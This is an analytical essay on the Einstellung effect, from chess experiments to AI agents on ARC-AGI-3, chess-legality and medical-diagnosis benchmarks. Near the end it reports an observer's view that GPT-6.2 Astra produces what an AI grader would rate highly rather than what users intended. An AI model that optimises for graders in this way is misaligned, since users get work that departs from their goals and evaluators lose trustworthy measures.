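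The researchers measured the size of the effect by giving weaker players the altered position, which lacked the familiar mate. The figures in brackets are average Elo ratings, for which one standard deviation is 200 points.

| Stronger players, familiar mate available | Found the mate in three | Weaker players, familiar mate removed | Found the mate in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters (2443) | 50% | Class A (1895) | 63% |
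| Masters (2305) | 18% | Class B (1677) | 13% |
| Candidate masters (2129) | 0% | Class C (1506) | 0% |

The familiar idea reduced strong players to roughly the level of players three standard deviations below them, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game. The estimate from this position alone is rough, because the 18 percent and 13 percent were two players out of 11 and one out of eight, and two scores of zero may hide a difference. But a second experiment, with 36 other experts and four positions from more ordinary play, gave much the same result. With the familiar move available, international masters and grandmasters together found the best move 92 percent of the time, masters 69 percent and candidate masters 35 percent. When the researchers removed the familiar move, the three weaker groups scored 91, 66 and 47 percent.

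The researchers showed 12 other strong players both solutions to the first problem and asked how many of their colleagues would find the shorter one. The players guessed 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters, but the true figures were 18 percent and zero. These guesses probably reflect hindsight as well as faith in expertise, since people who already know the better answer may find it hard to imagine missing it. Still, a colleague's assurance that no master could make a certain mistake is poor evidence that none will.

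One alternative explanation is that the players stopped too soon. In the first experiment, the candidate masters searched for a shorter mate for about eight seconds before giving up. When the smothered mate was no longer available, they took two minutes on average to find the shorter one. The researchers reply that the grandmasters who succeeded had searched for no longer than the players who failed. That rules out greater effort as the grandmasters' advantage, but weaker players may still have needed more time.

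Eye tracking provided better evidence. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), the same researchers recorded where candidate masters looked while they worked on the first problem. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) compares their gaze on squares that mattered only for the smothered mate with their gaze on squares that mattered only for the shorter mate in three. The players said they were looking for a quicker win, but their eyes kept returning to the smothered mate squares, and they spent little time on the squares for the mate in three. None of them found it. A separate group, who saw only the altered board, at first divided their attention evenly between the two sets of squares, then settled on those for the mate in three shortly before they announced the solution.

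In their magazine article of the same title, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) report that the five players with the familiar mate took an average of 37 seconds to declare it the fastest. Players of similar strength who had never seen the original position took the same average time to find the shorter mate on the altered board, so lack of time probably doesn't fully explain why the five missed it. One of them replied, "No, it is impossible," when the five learned that the shorter mate had been there all along.

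The proposed explanation is that the first pattern a player thinks of directs their attention to whatever is relevant to it. The player then collects more evidence for that first idea while believing they are searching with an open mind. If this explanation is right, a person's sincere report that they looked for alternatives is weak evidence that they considered any.

### When more expertise protects

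In the same experiments, the grandmasters also saw the smothered mate first but still found the better line, which is evidence against the pessimists' view. In the second experiment, the strongest players often saw the best move immediately, before the familiar one, and usually found it within seconds when they did not. Bilalić and his co-authors conclude that greater expertise is the remedy for inflexibility in experts.

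Their explanation is that the best players have stored even rare solutions well enough to retrieve them while a common one competes for attention. This protects players only if they already know the better answer or something close to it. In a third experiment, twelve specialists in one opening rejected a standard plan because a misplaced bishop spoiled it. They then saw a position where the bishop was on the same bad square, but other changes made the plan sound again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and all seven of the other players failed. Most of the players considered the plan and dismissed it, so they were misled by a warning sign they had learned correctly. The grandmasters who succeeded were dissatisfied with the other plans and went back to examine the rejected one more closely.

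Bilalić and McLeod report that even grandmasters failed when the position was tricky enough. An average grandmaster is more than five standard deviations above the mean rated player, and few professions could identify people of that standard.

Missing a faster way to win does little harm, so it matters whether players also choose familiar moves that lose. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at that part of the board. The experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. On three other problems the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players can see that a blunder fails,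 but get no such feedback from a decent move.

But a bad move is not always so easy to recognize. In one position from the second experiment by Bilalić's group, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13 percent of the candidate masters found the right one. The effect seems most dangerous when the familiar action appears to work and the harm comes later. Several of Sheridan and Reingold's experts who went wrong said afterwards that they had doubted whether the familiar move was best. The chess studies recorded choices and eye movements rather than ratings of confidence, so they are stronger evidence for Kahneman's account of how a first idea persists than for his claim about how sure people feel.

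### Applying the conditions to an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent sorts repair requests for a housing association. It reads each tenant's message, decides how urgent the fault is and books a visit. The environment is fairly regular, because a message about water dripping through a light fitting usually means danger. When the agent marks a request as urgent, an engineer visits the same day and reports what was wrong. The developers use these reports to train the agent, so it meets both conditions on this part of the job.

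Requests that the agent marks as minor wait three weeks. By then some tenants have paid for the repair themselves and cancelled the visit, and the system records their requests as closed with no fault found. The agent's low ratings will look correct in its training data, much as the typhoid doctor's predictions seemed correct on his rounds. Its expertise is fractionated, in that it may learn to recognise its false alarms but not the emergencies it has dismissed. The association can discover this from its own records, however confident the agent says it is.

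Suppose the association now replaces its gas boilers with heat pumps. "No hot water and a clicking noise" used to describe a boiler that the tenant could reset, but now it describes a failing part. The agent reads the same words and gives the same low rating. Its skill with boilers was real, but the two conditions concern how skill develops in a stable environment, and we can't tell from them alone what happens to that skill when the environment changes. Feedback might eventually expose the mistake, but only after some tenants had gone without heat, and the agent would improve only if somebody then retrained it or corrected its memory.

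Kahneman and Klein recognised this problem in the simpler algorithms of their day. They wanted people to keep monitoring an algorithm's performance and any relevant changes in its environment, but warned that operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions.

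## The view that AI agents fail outside what they have learned

The most pessimistic view is that when an AI agent's environment changes, its skill extends only about as far as the patterns it has learned. On this view, an agent that seems to understand a task has seen a great many similar tasks in training and has little else to rely on when a task is new.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

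The theory behind this view comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 distinguished skill (how well a system performs a task) from intelligence (how efficiently it acquires new skills). He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training examples. A fair comparison has to consider how much built-in knowledge each system had, how much training it received, and how far the new tasks differed from the old ones.

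Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently someone learns new skills. Suppose a shop changes its refund rules, and a clerk who has handled ten thousand refunds needs three hundred examples to master the new ones, while a colleague in her first week needs three. By Chollet's definition, the newcomer is more intelligent, even though the clerk was faster under the old rules. Skill that comes from practice can exceed any human's and still have gaps. For example, amateurs have beaten the strongest Go programs with odd strategies.

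Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure the ability to acquire skills. It is a set of puzzles on coloured grids, each with its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the test. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) restates the theory for current systems. It holds that a language model answering without intermediate steps can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. Reasoning models, which write out such steps before they answer, can adapt to some new tasks. The foundation expects them to automate work wherever the underlying model knows enough about the field and each answer can be checked exactly, as code can be with software tests. These requirements resemble Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. The foundation infers that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the field in a way that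 human reasoning does not.

One piece of evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second version of the puzzles. In its reasoning, the model called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. These are the usual colours for those numbers in ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test. The foundation concludes that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show how much of the model's score came from familiarity with the puzzles.

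On one variant of a game in the third version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent with scaffolding from a team at Duke University. On a different game, it scored zero both with and without the scaffolding. The foundation attributes the difference to people having supplied a strategy that suited the first game. If so, the model could carry out that strategy but could not find it by itself.

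But the foundation draws too sharp a contrast between AI models and people. The chess masters who missed the mate in three could reason well, and the grandmasters who found it probably did so because they had memorized rarer solutions. People's reasoning also depends on what they know. The theory needs evidence that AI models' performance drops more than people's when familiar patterns no longer apply.

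### Chess boards without familiar patterns

Pleiss and colleagues looked for such a loss by giving each model 500 chess positions of each kind: common openings, near-common positions reached by ten random moves for each side, and random boards. The model read each position as a line of letters and digits and had to reply with its best move and a short reason. The share of illegal moves is the most telling measure because the rules are the same in every position, whereas a strange position may simply be harder to play well.

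| Model and setting | Common | Near-common | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT-5 figures come from a second count that used the start and target squares the model gave for each move. In standard chess notation, GPT-5's rate on random boards with minimal reasoning was at least 70 percent.

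On one of the random boards, White's king is in check and a white pawn is one step from promotion. GPT-3.5, an older model, promoted the pawn. Promotion is usually the right move from that square, but here it was illegal because it left the king in check. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also failed to address the check and proposed an illegal knight move. With moderate reasoning, it recognised the check and found a legal reply, but the move effectively lost the game.

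Checks explain much of the result. Because the pieces stood on random squares, the side to move was in check on 54 percent of the random boards, compared with 0.4 percent of the common positions. Boards with a check accounted for 57 to 97 percent of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. The pattern is weaker without checks, but it persists. GPT-4o made illegal moves in 33 percent of near-common positions without a check and 52 percent of random ones. The random boards were unfamiliar, but they also tested the models' weakness in handling check far more often.

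Claude's 72 percent rate of illegal moves on random boards needs a further correction, because more than half of those recorded moves were answers it never finished. Over all 1,500 positions, 14.4 percent of Claude's answers were unreadable as moves, compared with less than 1 percent for every other model, and the researchers counted these answers as illegal. Most were unfinished because they hit a limit on reply length, which Anthropic's interface requires and the researchers set at 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude hit the limit 201 times, 200 of them on random boards, because it started reasoning in plain text instead of giving its move in the required format. Without these replies, its rate of illegal moves on random boards is 54.3 percent.

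Pleiss and colleagues count the unfinished replies as failures because the prompt demanded a short answer in a fixed format. That scoring is fair, but a long, unfinished reply is not a confident failure. Such replies almost never occurred on the other boards, so an operator could have used them as a warning.

With more reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on common and near-common positions and about four fifths fewer on random boards. On random boards where it was not in check, only 0.9 percent of its moves were illegal. Pleiss and colleagues still suspect, based on the quality of the moves, that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much each move lost, measured in pawns, and counted an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. Reasoning cut the average loss by 77 percent on common positions, 85 percent on near-common ones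 and 65 percent on random boards. Because the loss fell less on random boards than on common positions, it went from about 16 times the loss on common positions to about 25 times.

GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each random board and 3,400 on each common position. Its improvement per 1,000 tokens was therefore 3.8 percent on random boards, compared with 22.5 percent on common positions.

Neither comparison is strong evidence for the researchers' suspicion. The ratio rose to 25 because the loss on common positions had shrunk to about an eighth of a pawn. The improvement per 1,000 tokens falls whenever a problem takes longer to work out, and human players would also need longer on a random board. If reasoning only retrieved memorised patterns, it should have helped little with the rules on boards where few patterns apply. But GPT-5 still lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move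 on the random boards, enough to lose a game against any competent player.

From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70 percent on common positions but by only 6 percent on random boards. Chollet's theory predicts this pattern if developers have mostly been adding skill.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not vary familiarity without also changing the number and arrangement of the pieces. They also did not test human players. They expect that people would slow down on random boards but not break the rules, and cite an experiment in which experts and novices spotted double checks in an unfamiliar notation with errors less than 1 percent of the time. But spotting a double check is much easier than choosing a move from a line of text, so it is still unclear how people would compare.

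Most of these failures seem to have occurred because the models had no learned pattern that supplied a good move and did not reliably fall back on the rules. With its pawn promotion, GPT-3.5 seems more likely to have applied a learned pattern that did not fit, but the study did not measure confidence. A simple program that checks whether a move is legal would catch these errors before they did any harm.

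### One changed detail in a patient's history

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models show the Einstellung effect when a patient's history points away from the diagnosis that the rest of the case suggests. They started with DDXPlus, a set of computer-generated patient records covering 49 diseases, and kept the records in which the two most likely diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model turned each record into a patient's account. The model then replaced the details that distinguished the correct disease from its closest rival with details that pointed to the rival, and changed nothing else.

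The result was 5,383 pairs of cases. At least two of three AI judges had to agree that each altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians examined 1,500 of the pairs and found 96 percent acceptable.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, a racing heart and low blood oxygen, and a relative has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the original case, the man has also had one, and the correct answer is another pneumothorax. In the altered case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, so the correct answer is a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The tested model answered pneumothorax both times. A doctor would probably order a scan before deciding, but the test allowed only a diagnosis.

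The main measure is the bias trap rate. If *N* is a number of pairs, the formula is:

bias trap rate = *N*(original case right and same diagnosis repeated for the altered case) / *N*(original case right)

GPT-5, for example, diagnosed the original case correctly in about 2,923 pairs (54.3 percent). In about 1,516 of those pairs, it gave the altered case the same diagnosis, so its bias trap rate is 52 percent. It diagnosed both cases correctly in about 849 pairs and gave the altered case a different wrong diagnosis in the remaining 558.

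The table divides the results of other models in the same way. The last three columns cover only pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly. They may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Original case right | Altered case right | Same diagnosis repeated (bias trap rate) | Other wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
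| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models fall into the trap more often, because they have learned the usual associations so well that they overlook evidence against them. They call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". Their figures give the claim little support. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two models were right equally often on the altered cases. When Claude was wrong, it more often chose a third disease, which doesn't count towards the trap rate. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table mainly because its errors were scattered over many diseases. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly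 fits the claim, since it did well on the original cases and unusually badly on the altered ones.

The claim is also meant to cover model size, yet the paper reports no meaningful correlation between size and robustness. Among the three Qwen3 models, the smallest, with 14 billion weights, fell into the trap 54 percent of the time. The other two, with 32 billion and 235 billion, did so 43 percent of the time.

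The trap rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that chose at random between the two diseases in each pair would have a trap rate of 50 percent, close to GPT-5's. But it would also get the altered case right half the time, and no model in the table got more than 29 percent of those cases right. The low share of correct answers is therefore better evidence of the Einstellung effect than the trap rate is.

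Lack of knowledge alone does not explain the errors. For every pair of cases, at least two of the three AI judges (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had accepted the new diagnosis when they saw it. Yet all three usually got the altered case wrong when they had to make the diagnosis themselves. Approving an answer is easier than producing one, but the chess masters showed the same gap when they found the shorter mate only after the familiar one was no longer possible.

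Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5 to sort its own errors and those of two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, into three types. Human experts checked only some of the sorting. In "blindness", the model's written reasoning never mentions the decisive detail. In "underthinking", it mentions the detail but settles on the usual diagnosis without following it up. In "overthinking", it invents an explanation that makes the detail fit the wrong disease. The shares for GPT-5 were about 35 percent blindness, 43 percent underthinking and 22 percent overthinking. The paper's introduction describes the last two as shares of the cases in which the model mentioned the detail, but the three figures add up to 100, so they are probably shares of all the errors.

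These are false matches. The overthinking cases come closest to confident ones, because the model had the contrary evidence and reasoned its way to dismissing it. But like the chess study, the experiment did not ask the models how sure they were. Each model had to name one disease, so its answer could not show whether it rated two diseases about equally likely.

A routine that makes a model look for contrary evidence helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues built an agent on Qwen3-32B that lists the patient's symptoms separately from its first guesses, searches the medical literature for findings that distinguish the candidate diseases, and marks down any disease whose expected signs are missing. It also draws on stored examples from 853 training cases. The agent diagnosed 69 percent of the original cases correctly, up from 40 percent. Its trap rate, or how often it repeated the old diagnosis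 in pairs whose original case it had solved, fell from 43 to 34 percent.

### Games without instructions

A diagnosis draws on medical knowledge that the models already had, so it tests skill more than the ability to acquire new skills. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, comes closer to testing that ability, as he intended. It has 135 small handmade games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and any likeness to existing games, so that players would need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

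Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people completed. Half of the successful attempts took 8.1 minutes or less. The 100 percent human success rate in *ARC-AGI-3* means that some people can solve each game, not that most people can solve them all. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

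The AI models did far worse. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. The scoring magnifies the gap because it squares each agent's efficiency, so an agent that needs 100 actions where a good human player needs ten receives 1 percent for that level instead of 10 percent. Even with this scoring, an agent that understood the games would score higher than these models did.

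ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out what went wrong, and published the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the standard test, so its runs came from a special mode that asked the model to describe its thinking. The analysis gives examples of three types of failure but does not count how often each occurred.

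The most common failure was to learn what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key turned a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. Both observations were correct, but the agent never worked out that the goal was to combine these actions to copy the picture in the corner.

In other runs, the agent mistook the game for one it already knew. The foundation highlights the example of ls20, a game whose task ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* describes as moving through a map and changing a symbol until it matches another object. GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout, an arcade game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Shapes at the top of the screen looked like bricks, another shape looked like the paddle, and the object in the middle could pass for the ball.

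Matching the game to Breakout gave the agent reasons to do things such as move the paddle under the ball, but no reason to change a symbol. The agent therefore spent its moves testing the wrong idea and scored zero. A few moves could have exposed the mistake. In Breakout the ball keeps moving and bounces off whatever it hits, so an object that does neither is not a ball. In Klein's terms, the agent had a pattern but did not use the expectations that came with it.

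GPT-5.5's match was wrong, but the agent expressed doubt about it, which weakens this example as evidence of confidence. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the agent as reasoning that the game "could be more like 'Breakout'" and that the central object "might be the ball". An observer reading the agent's notes could have seen this doubt.

A confident false match is easier to see in the third type of failure, in which the agent wins a level without having worked out why. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. It won anyway because the level was so simple. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus settled on the rule "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. Like the typhoid doctor's results, the first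 win was clear feedback in favour of a wrong idea.

The two models tended to fail in different ways. ARC Prize reports that Opus was quicker to form a theory and more likely to persist with a false one. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but had trouble settling on one. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then went on to compare the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. An operator would notice this wavering more easily than Opus's persistence with a false theory.

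Stronger models have since cast doubt on how permanent these failures are. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The test's settings may also have caused part of the early weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official setup and 38.3 percent when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it played. Chollet accepts such differences as long as companies report them along with the cost.

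An agent that forgets its reasoning between moves will struggle to build a theory of any game, so the early scores probably understate what the models could learn. But better memory alone would not have helped Opus 4.7 in ka59, because the agent did retain its theory, which was false.

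## The view that stronger AI agents can work out unfamiliar situations

Early in 2026, the best AI models scored about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the benchmark's games. Optimists infer that the leading models have largely moved past relying on stored patterns. If they are right, a strong agent can handle an unfamiliar situation as a capable person does, by trying things, working out the rules and using them to plan.

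### Nearly every game solved

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only what it writes in its notes. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows long. Testers can separately set how much the model reasons before each reply.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only (standard) | Reasoning preserved |
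|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The setup affected the score more than the effort did. The second setup lets the model remember its own thinking, as human players do, but adds no hints about the games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in crediting the scaffolding for the high score. But TNW is right to object to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol got its score in the standard setup, where Astra got 62.7 percent.

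Astra also learned quickly. In the maximum-effort run with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't raise it. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they could win.

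Luck and brute force cannot explain such a result. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and the test stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as the median person. They also checked that the games differed, judging two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

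Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Astra appeared more than five months after the test did, long enough for a developer to generate many such games and train on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, and the private games used for scoring were designed to differ from the public ones. Any such practice would probably have taught general habits, such as pressing each key once to see what moves. Those habits would also be learned patterns, in which an unexplained game prompts the agent to experiment.

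Other companies soon matched the result. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent. The standard setup remains harder. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports a score of 70.3 percent there for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79 percent for Fable 5.2.

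The optimists' claim applies only to leading models. In the same list, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7 percent on the second version of the puzzles but 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A better setup might raise the ARC-AGI-3 score, but an operator who chooses a cheaper model cannot assume that it explores as well as Astra.

### Turning a game into rules

Astra's notes give some idea of how it succeeded. In one game, s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra recorded the length of each mechanism and the position of each control. For example, the entry "rotate=(49,18)" meant that clicking at those coordinates rotated a mechanism. Astra then wrote its plan as a sequence of changes, such as extending one mechanism to length three and retracting another to length two.

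Notes like these record what each control does as well as which moves worked. An agent that knows which control changes which length can calculate the outcome of a combination it has never tried, and can reject a bad plan without trying it. Astra's notes described the game it was playing, whereas GPT-5.5 had compared its game with Breakout and drawn actions from that different game.

In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run programs. One game, tu93, was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Klein's fire commanders made the same check when they watched for the smoke to change colour, but Astra made it explicit. The human testers had no such tools, so this trial is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people.

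Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the model appears to be a genuine advance. He has long criticized language models and argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he sees Astra's notes as a vindication. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust this ability is.

### Chess rules without chess judgment

A much smaller model provides better-controlled evidence because its makers knew exactly what was in its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess model with 270 million weights on more than 500 million positions, each labeled with the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranked best. The model picks a move without searching through possible continuations.

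Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only after a pawn promotes, and they made up less than half a percent of the data. The researchers then tested the model on these positions and on others even further from normal play, without restricting it to legal moves.

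| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model had learned more than a list of positions and answers. It solved the unfamiliar puzzles almost as well as ordinary ones and broke the rules on them only four times in 1,000, each time by moving a pinned piece, which exposed its king.

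The model did about as well as chance on the boards in the last row, where White has two to four rooks and as many as 15 knights against a lone king. By a rough count, White typically has 60 to 70 legal moves on these boards, so a random choice would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.5 percent of the time. The model matched it 2 percent of the time. Its move was among Stockfish's ten best 13.8 percent of the time, which is also about what chance would give. The measure is harsh, since White is so far ahead that many moves must win, but it gives no evidence that the model could pick good moves in these positions.

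Comparing the 90 percent of legal moves with the figures from Pleiss and colleagues, who tested language models on random boards, does not show which kind of model follows the rules better. Checks caused most of the illegal moves they found, but here Black has only a king, so White can never be in check or have a pinned piece.

A model that still follows the rules but no longer makes good choices could be harder for an operator to supervise than one that fails at both. A program that rejects illegal moves would accept nearly all of this model's moves on the crowded boards, including the pointless ones.

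Whole games in Chess960 gave mixed results. This variant shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. In an earlier study, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) let a 9-million-weight model play on the website Lichess. Its rating was 2054 in standard chess but 1539 in Chess960, and they concluded that the change was too great for their models to handle. The model of Mészáros and colleagues had almost the same Lichess rating in both games. It scored 1550 in standard chess, ahead of 48.5 percent of players, and 1571 in Chess960, ahead of 42.9 percent.

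The later model was 30 times larger, which may explain some of the difference, but the opponents probably mattered too. Ruoss and colleagues' model played mainly against other programs. When Mészáros and colleagues entered theirs in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it too did worse at Chess960, finishing fifth of six instead of third. They suggest that Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way whatever the starting position, whereas people, like the model, can rely less on the openings and patterns they have memorised. If so, the model kept its rating on Lichess partly because its human opponents also played worse at Chess960.

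The model did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It made legal moves about 96 percent of the time but came last in the tournament. According to the paper's table, it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black, but that is the total for both colours. Some of the wins as Black may owe more to luck than to adaptation, because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess and is Black's whole aim in Horde.

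### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Research mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can produce answers they have not stored. OpenAI mentions in its discussion of the ARC-AGI-3 setups that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture states that if a network of points joined by links can't be split by removing any one link, then there is a set of loops such that every link lies on exactly two of them.

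Sol could not have retrieved the solution, because nobody had solved the problem before. It had presumably learned many of the methods it used, as any mathematician does. An agent that can combine known methods into a new proof is not limited to situations its training covered, so the strict version of the pessimists' view is false.

Yet the same model scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and only 38 percent on the easier public games even with its reasoning preserved. Its skill at working out new answers in mathematics did not fully carry over to these games, which fits the ARC Prize Foundation's claim that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge of the field.

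Mathematics also lets an agent find out whether it is right, because a formal proof is written so that software can check every step. DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2*, an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that 1,000 agents running on Claude Fable 5.2 completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in nearly 30 hours. Mathematicians had known the theorem was true since the 1990s, so the difficulty was getting every detail through the software's checks. The same number of agents running on an older model, Claude Opus 5.5, had finished 26 percent after 18 hours and 27 percent after 30, and then made no further progress. Their failure was obvious and did no damage, because the software doesn't accept an unfinished proof as complete.

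### When trying things has a price

The games are similarly forgiving. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and each game has a small set of actions and a definite end. Some let the player undo a move, and the only penalty for a mistake is lost points. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

In many real tasks, an agent cannot experiment without consequences. It cannot send a payment to the wrong supplier to see what happens, and a driverless car cannot safely test whether a closed road is really closed. Often there is also no reliable way to check the result. If an agent summarises a contract and leaves out the one unusual clause, the summary may still read well. Marcus expects models such as Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

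Early reports on GPT-6.2 Astra give this some support. Mowshowitz, a commentator who collects users' experiences, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user meant. This is one observer's summary, but it concerns a model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. A game moves to the next level when the player has found the right goal, but a user may not notice until much later that the model pursued a slightly different goal from the one they intended.

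Paid work comes closer to these conditions. *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced a benchmark in October 2025 that gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, up from 17.9 percent for the previous version, according to DoNews.

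This is a large gain in competence, but it does not show how agents handle unfamiliar situations. A freelance project can be long and difficult and still resemble thousands of others. An agent may produce a good product animation because it learned from many others, or a bad one simply because it lacks skill. To measure how agents handle novelty, the index would have to separately score the projects that require departing from normal practice. Its projects also come with a brief, and somebody inspects the result before anyone relies on it.

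### Knowing when to explore

The optimists have shown that strong agents can work out new rules when they set out to do so, but it is still disputed whether an agent will notice that it needs to. An ARC-AGI-3 game comes without instructions, so any player knows from the first screen that it has to find the rules. An open problem in mathematics is also known to be difficult from the start. An agent gets no such warning when an unfamiliar situation looks ordinary.

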